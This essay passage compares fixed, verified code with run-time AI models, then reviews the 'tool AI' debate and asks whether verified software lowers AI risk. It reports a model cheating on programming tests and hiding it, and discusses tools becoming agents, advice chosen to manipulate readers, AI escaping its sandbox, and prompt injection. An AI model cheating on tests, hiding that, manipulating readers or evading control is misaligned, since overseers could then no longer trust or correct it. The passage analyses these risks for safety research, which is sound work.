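Better models also make fixed code cheaper to write, so improvements in model price and quality do not only favor calling a model on every run. If a coding agent reduced the setup cost from $20,000 to $2,000, then at $50 of harm fixed code would become cheaper than the run-time model after about 30,000 runs instead of 301,000.

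At $50 of harm, proofs would have to get much cheaper for verified code to be the cheapest option. Its setup cost would have to fall below $24,500, so the proof could add at most $4,500 to the cost of fixed code. At $5,000 of harm, verified code would still be the cheapest option with a setup cost of up to $470,000.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is pessimistic about how quickly this will happen. From limited data, it estimates that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's size. If L lines took P person-years, n lines would take

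$$P\left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^2.$$

Verifying seL4's roughly 10,000 lines took 20 person-years. By extrapolation, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 100 times the work for ten times the code. The essay's forecast is that AI will make proofs three to ten times faster over the next few years. A tenfold speedup would reduce the 2,000 person-years to 200.

The proof about the xv6 kernel suggests that this is too low. By the essay's formula, xv6's 6,657 lines should have taken about nine person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, working with agents, took 102 days, which is about seven person-months even if both worked on nothing else, or roughly a sixteenth of the estimate. The comparison is loose because the theorems proved about the two kernels differ. It also doesn't test whether effort grows with the square of the size, which matters more for a program as large as Linux.

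Changes to the requirement add to the cost. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that a new feature needs its own proof and can break existing ones. Suppose each change costs a fifth of the original setup cost, or $4,000 for fixed code and $20,000 for verified code, while changing a prompt costs nothing. At $50 of harm, 12 changes over the million runs bring fixed code to $73,555, slightly more than the model. At $5,000, verified code remains cheaper than fixed code until the 24th change. In practice, changing a prompt also costs something, because it can alter answers that used to be right, so the team has to rerun its tests.

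### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula requires an error rate, which teams seldom know. To be 95% confident that a component fails in fewer than 0.01% of cases, a team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, on inputs like those the component will receive in use. The share of errors that go undetected is even harder to measure, because someone has to recheck results that looked fine. With the illustrative model, one result in 1,000 is wrong and undetected, so a careful review of 1,000 random results has a 37% chance of finding no such errors.

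Errors also tend to cluster. An average error rate of 0.1% could mean that fixed code has a 1% chance of containing a bug that affects a tenth of all runs. At $5,000 of harm per error, the expected loss is still $500,000, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $50 million. If staff notice nine errors out of ten, they will probably spot such a bug early and fix it, so the real loss should be much smaller. Clustered errors are most dangerous when no one is checking, or when whoever checks makes the same mistake. A faulty specification can cause clustered errors in verified code, since it can make the program wrong in every case that the fault affects.

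Averages are also misleading for very large losses. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $100,000, but a company worth $1 billion would be foolish to treat that risk like a $100,000 bill. It would be worse to put a price on passengers' lives this way.

A component's error rate in normal use doesn't hold under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs. Anyone who finds a single input that fixed code handles wrongly can send it repeatedly, and the code will fail every time. Prompt injection exposes a model in the same way. For a component that strangers can reach, engineers should ask whether any harmful input exists, however rare it is in normal use. That favours a proof that none exists, or a design in which the input can't trigger the harmful action.

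### Check the output or qualify the tool

Aviation's rule for this choice long predates language models and starts from the severity of a failure rather than an estimated error rate. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level, with Level A for the most critical. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts the industry standard DO-178C, together with DO-330 for software tools, as one way to show that software meets the agency's requirements.

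Under these standards, a manufacturer that relies on a tool without verifying its output must qualify the tool by collecting evidence that it can be trusted for that use. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) shows how much the required work varies. If a program turns diagrams into source code for Level A software and nobody checks the code against the diagrams, the program needs the highest qualification level and must meet 76 objectives. A tool that only checks software can miss an error but can't introduce one, so it usually needs the lowest level, with 14 objectives.

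Whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether someone checks its output. An aircraft manufacturer tests the compiled program, so it normally doesn't need to qualify an ordinary compiler, and it can use an unproved one if the tests are good enough.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that writes aircraft software. Nobody has to qualify the model if engineers review and test its code as thoroughly as the standard requires, but they would have to qualify it if they skipped the review because the model is usually right. At the lowest qualification level, the manufacturer needs no evidence of how the tool was developed, so a neural network's opacity need not be an obstacle, though it is a serious one at the highest level. EASA (2026) acknowledges that deriving a learned system's behaviour from requirements, as engineers do with conventional software, can be hard.

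Manufacturers can't avoid the problem by having a model write the code generator instead. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that, except at the lowest qualification level, tools used to build a qualified tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. But a manufacturer may use a qualified tool to verify an unqualified tool's output, and DO-330 gives guidance on this. The qualified tool could be a proof checker, and the manufacturer would then have to qualify the checker instead of the model.

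In September 2026, EASA took the same position on AI-based tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool's level of qualification should match the risk.

The rules for learned components that run on the aircraft itself are less settled. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It wants evidence about the training data, the conditions in which the component will operate, its robustness and its performance in service. In June 2026, EASA released a further paper that extends the draft guidance to operations with no person present. The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which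 are writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE is now aiming for 31 December.

Car makers have a similar rule. Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, grades a software tool by whether its faults could affect safety and how likely someone is to catch them. According to the consultancy Model Engineering Solutions, the newer standard ISO/PAS 8800 recommends the same method for tools used to develop AI systems. For learned components in the car itself, ISO (2024) adds chapters on how their errors arise and how to manage their safety. A more general standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still a draft. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

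### A cryptographic routine

A company that needs to encrypt its customers' messages should use a verified routine if it can, because the answers to all six questions favor one. A published standard defines the right answer, and verified code exists for most modern algorithms. The routine may run billions of times, so a setup cost of $100,000 is negligible per run. An undetected mistake can expose every message, attackers can send any input, and the standard rarely changes.

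The work of fitting verified code into existing software is easy to overlook. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified library for secure web connections that few people use. Programs written for OpenSSL can't switch to miTLS without changes, because its functions are different. Mozilla did adopt HACL\*, a verified cryptography library, but the style of the generated code was an obstacle.

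A model can write the connecting code, as Trail of Bits proposed. If no verified version exists for the company's processor, a model can also try to write one and its proof, as LLMs did for Verified Garbage.

### A database migration across many files

Suppose a shop wants to move its customers' addresses into a separate table. The old table has ten million rows, and 400 source files refer to it. Moving the rows and updating the files are separate jobs because they require such different numbers of runs.

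Editing the files takes at most 400 runs, and the result is ordinary code. An existing refactoring tool can handle plain references to the old table. A model is better suited to the rest, such as database queries that the program assembles from pieces of text, and writing a special tool for them would rarely be worth the cost. With the illustrative figures and $5,000 of harm, using a model for all 400 files costs about $2,000, compared with $20,200 for custom fixed code. Even if the model cost $1 per file, the total would be only $2,400. The compiler and the shop's tests can catch many of the bad edits.

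Moving the data takes ten million runs, one per row. A model that copied each row itself would cost $220,000 and, at the assumed error rate, leave 10,000 undetected mistakes. The model should instead write a script that the shop can test on a copy of the database.

The shop can also state exactly what the script must do, but that statement has to include what the script must leave unchanged. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* shows how easily people forget this. A user asks to delete two text files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires only that both be gone afterwards. A program that deletes every text file meets that specification, so Meijer adds a condition that all other files remain.

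The shop's specification should require that every address appear once in the new database, attached to the right customer, and that every other column keep its old value. An ordinary program can compare the two databases and confirm this for all ten million rows. Because the script will run only once on the real data, this check is nearly as useful as a proof that the script is correct. A proof would make more sense for a company selling a migration tool to thousands of shops.

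### Reading invoices

Invoice reading can't be specified exactly, because nobody can write down what every supplier's layout means. Pattern rules also did badly on the mixed invoices that Trooskens and colleagues tested. Either a model or a person therefore has to read the invoices, and fixed code can handle the rest.

The illustrative error rate of 1% is much too low for this job, at least with the model in that test, which got about 80% of the key fields right. If we treat that as a 20% error rate, and assume that one error in ten goes undetected and each undetected error does $50 of harm, a million invoices would cost $1,022,000. Only $22,000 of that is for running the model. Halving the share of undetected errors would save $500,000, far more than any discount on tokens could. The company should therefore spend its money on checks. Fixed code can add up the line items and compare the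 sum with the total, look for a matching order, and send any invoice that fails these checks to a person.

Suppliers control what their invoices say, and a few suppliers may be dishonest. An invoice with a new bank account number could be genuine or fraudulent, and reading it correctly doesn't show which. The payment code should take the account number from the company's own records, and a person should have to approve any change to those records.

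Layouts change often, which is another reason not to write rules for each one. But the model may change too. Trooskens and colleagues warn that an update can require validating the workflow again, and that a fixed answer format won't reveal gradual drift in the values the model extracts. The company can detect this drift by having people reread a random sample of invoices every month.

### An access-control decision

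When someone tries to open a document, a program has to decide whether to allow it. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing the rules, together with a program that applies them. A rule either permits or forbids something. In a to-do list application, for example, one rule permits people to do anything with the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Cedar decides by a simple formula:

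$$\text{allow} \iff \text{some permit rule applies} \;\wedge\; \text{no forbid rule applies}.$$

Cedar makes access decisions constantly, a single wrong one can expose private data, and attackers can send any request they like. The rules change often, but they are separate from the program that applies them, so a company can change who may edit a list without redoing a proof.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a compromise between testing and proof. They wrote a simple version of Cedar in Lean and proved facts about it, for example that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. They then wrote the production version separately in Rust, and every day they run both versions on millions of random requests and rules to check whether the results agree. The Lean version has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, while the Rust code for parsing, making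 decisions and checking rules has 15,693.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance because its author misspelled the word `owner`, so a forbid rule with a spelling mistake could forbid nothing. Cedar's validator looks for such mistakes in advance, and a theorem about Cedar shows that a rule which passes the validator will never cause this kind of error, as long as the data has the expected form.

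While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator. One could make it run forever, and random testing had almost no chance of finding it. The tests found 21 other bugs, ten of them through disagreements between the Lean and Rust versions. Sometimes the Lean version was wrong. In one case both versions were defensible because they measured text length in different units, and the team dropped the feature as too confusing.

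In random testing, rules and requests generated separately usually refer to people and documents that don't exist, so they mostly test the error messages. The team therefore generates a description of the data first, then data that fits it, and then matching rules and requests. Even so, about a third of the conditions in the generated rules were simply "true" or "false" until the team added another generator.

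Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. In one, the Rust version evaluated `in` incorrectly, the operation that checks whether a person belongs to a group. That bug is worrying in an access-control system. Under the compromise, the theorems hold for the Lean version, so an attacker would look for a request that the Rust version handles differently.

The team had reasons not to close this gap. Running the Lean version in production would have meant debugging generated C code with few libraries and few experienced developers, and a fault in Lean's compiler could have introduced memory errors. The bug Claude later found in Lean's runtime makes that concern look justified. The tools available in 2024 could not prove the Rust code directly. Current tools may be able to, since Claude has used Verus, one of the tools the team had considered, to prove a Python interpreter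 written in Rust correct. A team starting today should at least try to prove the Rust code that makes the decision.

A model can help write access rules, but it shouldn't make the access decision itself. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues' *Cedar* (2024) describes a verified translation of Cedar rules into logical formulas, which a solver can use to search for a request that one set of rules allows and another refuses. Suppose a model drafts a change that should only let editors rename lists. An engineer can have the solver look for any other request that the new rules allow and the old ones refused. If it finds that interns can now delete lists, the draft is wrong, and the engineer can fix it before the new rules take effect.

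## The dispute over "tool AI"

Letting a model draft access rules, but not decide who gets in, resembles a broader proposal for making very capable AI safe, in which the AI would work out answers and show them to people, who would take any action themselves. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the name "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The alternative, agent AI, chooses and carries out actions towards a goal.

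### A program that only reports

Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group now called MIRI. The institute expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would be an agent, so it worked on how to give AGI goals that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky debated this by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who defended the institute, and asked why AGI couldn't work like Google Maps (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

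Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky's AGI would do the same for any question. It would turn the user's request into a scoring function U, use a fixed set of data D to predict the result of each possible action a, and find

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; U(\mathrm{predict}(a, D)).$$

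Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the institute, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, distinguishes tools from agents by what they do after selecting an action $a^*$. A tool displays $a^*$ with its likely consequences and the main alternatives, while an agent carries it out. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, people see both plans before either is carried out.

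Karnofsky thought that when the first step was separate, as it was in nearly all software, programmers could choose either version of the second. The tool version would have no goals of its own, so it might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to deceive anyone. He therefore expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

One objection was that a tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool would work from fixed data, and that it could recommend collecting more and explain why. Another objection was that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself. Karnofsky doubted this, and added that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. But Karnofsky never claimed that a tool would be safe no matter who used it, and a greedy owner could ask it how to build superweapons.

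### Why giving advice is harder than it sounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). One of his main objections is that the formula requires checking every possible action, which no program can do. Even a route planner doesn't check every route. A standard method called A\* keeps a list of partial routes and extends the one with the lowest $g + h$, where g is the travel time so far and h is an estimate of the time remaining. A faster version uses $g + wh$, with w greater than 1. If h is never too high, the resulting route takes at most w times as long as the best one. With w = 1.5, a driver whose best route takes two hours might get one that takes three.

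No such limit is known for a plan to cure a disease, and the answer depends on which plans the search can generate most easily. Yudkowsky points out that checking a solution to a Rubik's Cube is trivial, yet researchers took about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in 20. A tool that gave better answers than people would have to do that kind of research itself, so it would need much of the same machinery as a dangerous agent.

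The tool would also have to explain its answer. The true explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. Similarly, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence as a cancer cure when no human can check the claim. Programmers could reward the tool for plans that people understand, but then it would select words for their effect on the reader.

Yudkowsky borrows an example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

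The engineer Eric Drexler later offered a partial answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which distinguishes between scoring advice by what happens after someone hears it and scoring a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out. Only the first method rewards manipulation. Using the second deals with much of the disease example, but it doesn't help anyone check the DNA sequence, and Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

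Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that tool AI would make the institute's work unnecessary. He argued that designers of a tool would still need much the same specialists to predict what a powerful search would do with a formal objective. He also argued that the institute was not negligent in leaving tool AI out of its work, since the idea was not obvious and pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not suggested it either. That is a fair defence of the institute, but it isn't evidence about whether tool AI would work.

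In the comments, Karnofsky made the proposal more concrete using AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would carry out the policy only if they liked what they saw. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its future sensor readings, by combining a huge number of programs, and nobody knows what the programs' internal workings represent. There would be no simple way to translate the policy into a statement about people or cities. This objection is still relevant because neural networks are also hard to interpret.

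### How a tool could become an agent

Tallinn's main worry was that someone could connect a tool to a trivial "master" program that queries it for the best next step, carries out that step and repeats. In Tallinn's example, the program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be easy to write, but expected few people to want one. Karnofsky wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". A year later, Yudkowsky noted that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps.

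Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that the tool's own advice could lead to the same result. Suppose people ask a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which is fast and clever, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to let the tool act. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect or could simply lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

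Armstrong's argument requires the tool to count itself among the available resources. Google Maps searches over roads, so it can't recommend giving itself more power. One reply to Armstrong lists compilers, hammers and digital watches as tools that do not become agents. A compiler looks only for translations of the program it receives. A general planner has no such limit, so Armstrong's argument is a problem for Karnofsky's AGI but not for narrow software. Another comment concedes that it is unclear how far the toy example applies to real systems.

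### Why people might prefer agents

Even if tool AIs remained tools, people might not want them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern first makes the economic argument that if a person accounts for a share s of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/s times faster.

If a machine takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the process takes about 65 seconds, and removing the person saves 60 of them. So as the AI gets faster, its owner saves a larger share of the time by no longer checking it.

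The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People also mostly want results rather than advice, just as someone using a map wants to reach a destination, preferably without driving.

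This argument is strongest for new tasks that people check slowly. For repeated tasks, cost can favor fixed code, as at Azure, where such code replaced agents in handling many routine incidents.

Gwern's second argument is that agents also learn better. An agent can choose which parts of its input to study, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Suppose a lab has 100 measurements to divide between two drugs, and the results for one have a standard deviation of 1 and those for the other 3. With 50 measurements each, the variance of the estimated difference is

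$$\frac{1}{50} + \frac{9}{50} = 0.20.$$

With 25 and 75, it is

$$\frac{1}{25} + \frac{9}{75} = 0.16.$$

An even split would need 125 measurements to do as well. A program that can adjust the experiment as results come in can find the better split.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. As Gwern acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so it doesn't refute the case for accepting a weaker system because it is safer.

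In the learning argument, "action" includes even the choice of which road A\* examines next. That choice changes nothing outside the computer. Karnofsky's tool could make such choices freely, and could ask a person to run an experiment. The argument therefore counts against tools only where waiting for that person would slow learning too much. Programming is a good example, because a coding agent can run a test every few seconds and learn from each failure.

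Some evidence suggests that training models as agents matters. The research group METR measures the length of coding tasks AI can handle, based on how long they take people. *45 Thoughts About Agents* observes that progress on this measure seems to have sped up sharply with the first "reasoning model", which was roughly the first model trained as an agent. Other improvements may have contributed, and even these models had first learned a great deal by predicting text, without acting on anything.

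### Services, a three-way test and Scientist AI

Later proposals drop parts of Karnofsky's definition. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services would include agents, but only as one kind of product. Each service does a bounded task. For example, a translation system could encode more knowledge of history and chemistry than any human has and still only translate text.

Drexler argues that such services could together do everything people want from AGI. As AI improves, it can automate more human tasks, including AI development. Developing new services then becomes a service too, so no single agent has to rewrite itself. Drexler concludes that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value", but he warns that the same services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

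In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), Anthony Aguirre classifies AI systems by how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one are the least worrying, such as an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems with two need much more care, and Aguirre would not build systems with all three, at least for now. Everything without all three counts as Tool AI. Aguirre does not claim it is always safe, but its dangers differ in kind from those of systems with all three, as a chainsaw's differ from a pet tiger's.

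Aguirre would also combine limited AI components with ordinary software, so that only the whole system is both general and highly capable. People would make the system's important decisions, and its autonomous parts would need guarantees about what they can do, ideally mathematical proofs. Aguirre admits that giving up AGI could delay cures for diseases, but argues that people can still get the benefits later, whereas a disaster might be permanent.

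Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name a different set of three ingredients, which they call the "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one prevents most such risks. Their Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would output only probabilities.

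It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories. If D is the data, X the question, Y a possible answer and θ a theory, the ideal output is

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the risk of serious damage is 0.1% under one theory, which has a 90% chance of being right, and 40% under another, which has a 10% chance. The combined risk is about 4.1%. A safety check with a 1% limit would block the patch, although the risk under the more likely theory is below that limit.

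An ideal Scientist AI could not pick an answer for its effect on the reader, because each question has only one correct probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate this ideal. To discourage the network from imitating human deceit, they would train it to treat a written claim as evidence that someone made the claim, which may or may not be true.

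They would also have the Scientist AI make forecasts for an imaginary world in which it does not exist, which would prevent self-fulfilling predictions like the one in Yudkowsky's disease example. But such forecasts can be wrong when people act on them. For example, a traffic forecast made as if nobody would read it fails once thousands of drivers take the road it shows as empty.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do harm despite safety checks, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training directly rewards that. The proof depends on assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. Even if it holds, people could still use the predictor as part of an agent.

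Bengio and colleagues describe how that could happen. A user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal, and other software carries out the answers. This is essentially Tallinn's master program from 2011. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

### Three meanings of "tool"

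These proposals use one word for several properties. In the table, a system "advises" if it returns a result and leaves others to decide what to do with it.

| System | Written rules or learned? | Narrow or general? | Advises or acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Written rules | Narrow | Advises |
| Route planner | Mostly written rules | Narrow | Advises |
| AlphaGo | Learned, with a written search procedure | Narrow | Acts, but only within a game |
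| Chat model | Learned | General | Advises |
| Coding agent | Learned | General | Acts |

The definitions classify AlphaGo differently. Aguirre counts it as a tool because it is narrow and easy to control. Under Karnofsky's definition, it is an agent when it plays and a tool when it only displays its best moves. Bengio and colleagues consider a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and the same reasoning applies to AlphaGo.

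Written rules don't make a program passive, either. A high-frequency trading program can follow fixed rules and still buy and sell shares faster than anyone can intervene. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital to show how losses can mount before people work out what has gone wrong.

A compiler is a tool in a stronger sense than these proposals require. It advises, as Karnofsky wanted, and is narrow, but it also follows rules that people can read. Scientist AI would be learned and general, and so could many of Drexler's services and Aguirre's tools. A compiler's users also have an exact definition of a correct result, and with CompCert they have a proof that they will get one. Nobody can define a correct answer to "How should we cure this disease?" that exactly. Karnofsky's proposal relies on a person reading the tool's answer before acting on it, which helps only if that person can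 spot a bad answer.

### How the predictions turned out

For a while, Karnofsky's default picture looked accurate, because the first popular chat models were surprisingly general and did little besides answer questions. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a discussion from April 2023, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing this but thought Gwern was being proved right in the end, because developers were already turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

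As of late 2026, that judgement looks right. The leading models are general, and people widely use them as agents, even for work as demanding as the C compiler and the xv6 proof.

Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting can be separate steps. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work as a coding agent, depending on the ordinary software around it. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, as Tallinn warned, and many reasonable people were tempted to do so.

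Karnofsky's expectation that people would write the central algorithm themselves proved less accurate. Developers train models instead, and a model doesn't normally produce a readable list of every plan it considered with a score for each. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers therefore can't make AI a docile tool just by wanting to. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, which sometimes cheated on programming tests and, according to users, hid the cheating. It also says companies build agents because customers want them and investors are excited about them.

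Yudkowsky was right that software often becomes more valuable when it acts without asking. He was less clearly right about understanding what users want, which he called one of the "magical" parts of Karnofsky's design, meaning that nobody had explained how it would work. Language models later learned much of this from text, without the mathematical specification he had asked for. Another commenter pointed out in 2023 that a chat model asked to fill a cauldron would probably not flood the room. But the cheating on tests shows that a model can understand a request and still not carry it out faithfully.

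Drexler correctly expected AI to speed up its own development by automating research tasks. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, two OpenAI researchers reported in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. Drexler put less weight on single models that can translate, write code and give medical advice. Still, a coding agent that finishes its task and stops is closer to one of Drexler's services than to the self-transforming agents he argued against.

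Gwern's economic prediction has held up best. The evidence on learning is encouraging but less clear. Armstrong's argument remains largely untested because developers turned tools into agents without a tool suggesting it.

Karnofsky's views have changed too. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky recalls assuming that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, and thinking that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. Karnofsky later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. That conclusion removed one reason for reassurance, but it wasn't a rejection of tool AI. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which builds agents, and told Wiblin in an interview that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible.

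Part of the original proposal survives in the permissions that companies give their agents. At Azure and on Google's XLA compiler, for example, a person must still approve agents' changes. This approval is the slowest step, so companies will be under pressure to drop it as agents get faster.

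## Whether verified tools reduce the risk from advanced AI

If companies stop asking people to approve what agents do, safety will depend more on the software around those agents. Verified tools could reduce the risk in three ways. Developers could use code for decisions that models now make, proofs could leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, and people might eventually prove properties of AI systems themselves. These arguments rest on different facts, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

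### Leaving fewer decisions to models

The substitution argument has four premises:

1. A model does harm only through the decisions that people leave to it, including what it writes and what it tells people.
2. Fixed or verified code can take over many of those decisions.
3. Those decisions carry a worthwhile share of the total risk.
4. Companies won't use the savings to give models other decisions that are just as risky.

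Azure's network team has shown that code can take over many decisions from models, but it is unclear whether such decisions carry much of the risk from advanced AI. Fixed code at an insurer can prevent wrong refusals, which is a good reason to use it. People who fear losing control of AI, though, mostly worry about a few very capable general agents with broad access, doing long jobs such as AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that such agents account for 99% of the risk of a catastrophe and ordinary pipelines for 1%. Replacing three quarters of the model decisions in ordinary pipelines would then reduce that risk by less than 1%.

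Verified tools could still reduce the risk, because the same few models work in thousands of pipelines. If one of them had a hidden fault, or would do damage if it had the chance, it could harm hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. Replacing model calls with fixed code would leave fewer pipelines in which it could do harm. This suggests starting with the pipelines that control something important rather than those with the most model calls.

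Savings from verified tools can also lead to more use of models. Incidents at Azure roughly doubled while the share of runs without a model rose to about 45%. If runs also doubled, every 100 at the start became 200, of which 110 still involved a model. Only about 50 of the 200 let an agent choose its own steps, so the team did reduce the riskiest kind of use. But a company that saves money on routine work can easily spend it on agents for harder work.

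Another difficulty is that general agents wrote the proofs for Anthropic's 123 libraries and for the xv6 kernel, so a company that wants more verified tools has a reason to want stronger agents. Using an agent at build time is safer than leaving it in charge at run time, because a proof checker can examine what it delivers. But the checker doesn't limit what else the agent does while working, such as how it uses an internet connection.

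### Conjecture's plan for inspectable AI

*On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a roadmap for 2025 and beyond from the AI company Conjecture, takes substitution much further. Conjecture expects AI on its current path to replace people at everything, and thinks humanity would probably not survive that. It wants developers to treat AI as ordinary software, which engineers can read, test and repair part by part.

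The roadmap retells a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database. The code was so tangled that after changing one line, a programmer had to run millions of tests, which took days and usually turned up thousands of failures. Conjecture thinks neural networks are worse, because their developers can't test the parts separately. Developers can make a model more capable by adding data without understanding the model any better, whereas a programmer who doesn't understand a large program eventually can't extend it.

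Conjecture is also concerned that learned models make it harder to hold people responsible. If a programmer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts less visible, a court could find the line and its author. If a trained recommender does the same thing, the company can blame the algorithm.

The plan has five phases. Conjecture first built a service that handles databases and logins, so that a useful program can be as short as this:

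```
selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")
```

The next part is a programming language for combining such calls. It borrows ideas from the language Rocq users write proof steps in, which lets them undo a failed step with a single keyword.

Conjecture's third phase takes inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing and reusing small JavaScript programs. The model acted only through these programs, so people could in principle read each one before it ran, pause it while it ran, or study the record afterwards. Although Voyager's early programs had sensible names such as `craftChest.js`, later ones included `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. A library with thousands of those would be impossible to understand as a whole, even if people could read every line.

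The last two phases deal with the model itself. Conjecture would like to add one piece of knowledge to a model at a time, check what the model infers from it, and remove it if necessary. Ideally it would start with an "empty" model that had learned patterns but no facts, but it can't afford to build one. The final aim is software that solves problems using the steps a human would use, so that people can follow and audit them.

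The first three phases are close to what Trooskens and colleagues later did with insurance requests. These phases make the control flow readable but leave the model as opaque as before. A reader of the program above can see that it requests a mammal but not why the model chose a hamster. Only the last two phases would make the model itself easier to understand, and Conjecture calls much of the research in those phases highly speculative.

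Conjecture's plan also assumes that humanity decides not to race to superintelligence, and Conjecture admits that the plan doesn't prevent misuse. One reader complained that Conjecture's essay had "lost the plot" by attacking AI-generated art and coding assistants when the real danger was that AI might kill everyone. The complaint is a little unfair, since the essay opens with that danger, but it is partly right because the plan would make AI safer only after somebody else had stopped the race.

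### Leaving attackers fewer flaws

According to the hardening argument, attackers depend on flaws in software, and proofs can remove whole classes of flaws, so proved software will leave attackers with less to exploit. The argument applies to criminals, spies, and an AI system trying to break out of the computer where its developers are running it, and it doesn't require anyone to use fewer models.

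Open-source software has many security flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the ones its Claude models find. By 2 November 2026, the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. It had sent 3,225 of them to the projects' maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2%, although the confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and some that maintainers may see no need to fix.

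The models had produced 37,966 candidates in all, and Anthropic says people can't review them fast enough. Patches also take time to write, so the gap between 5,087 and 629 should shrink, but for now attackers with a similar model could find many of the same flaws before anyone fixes them.

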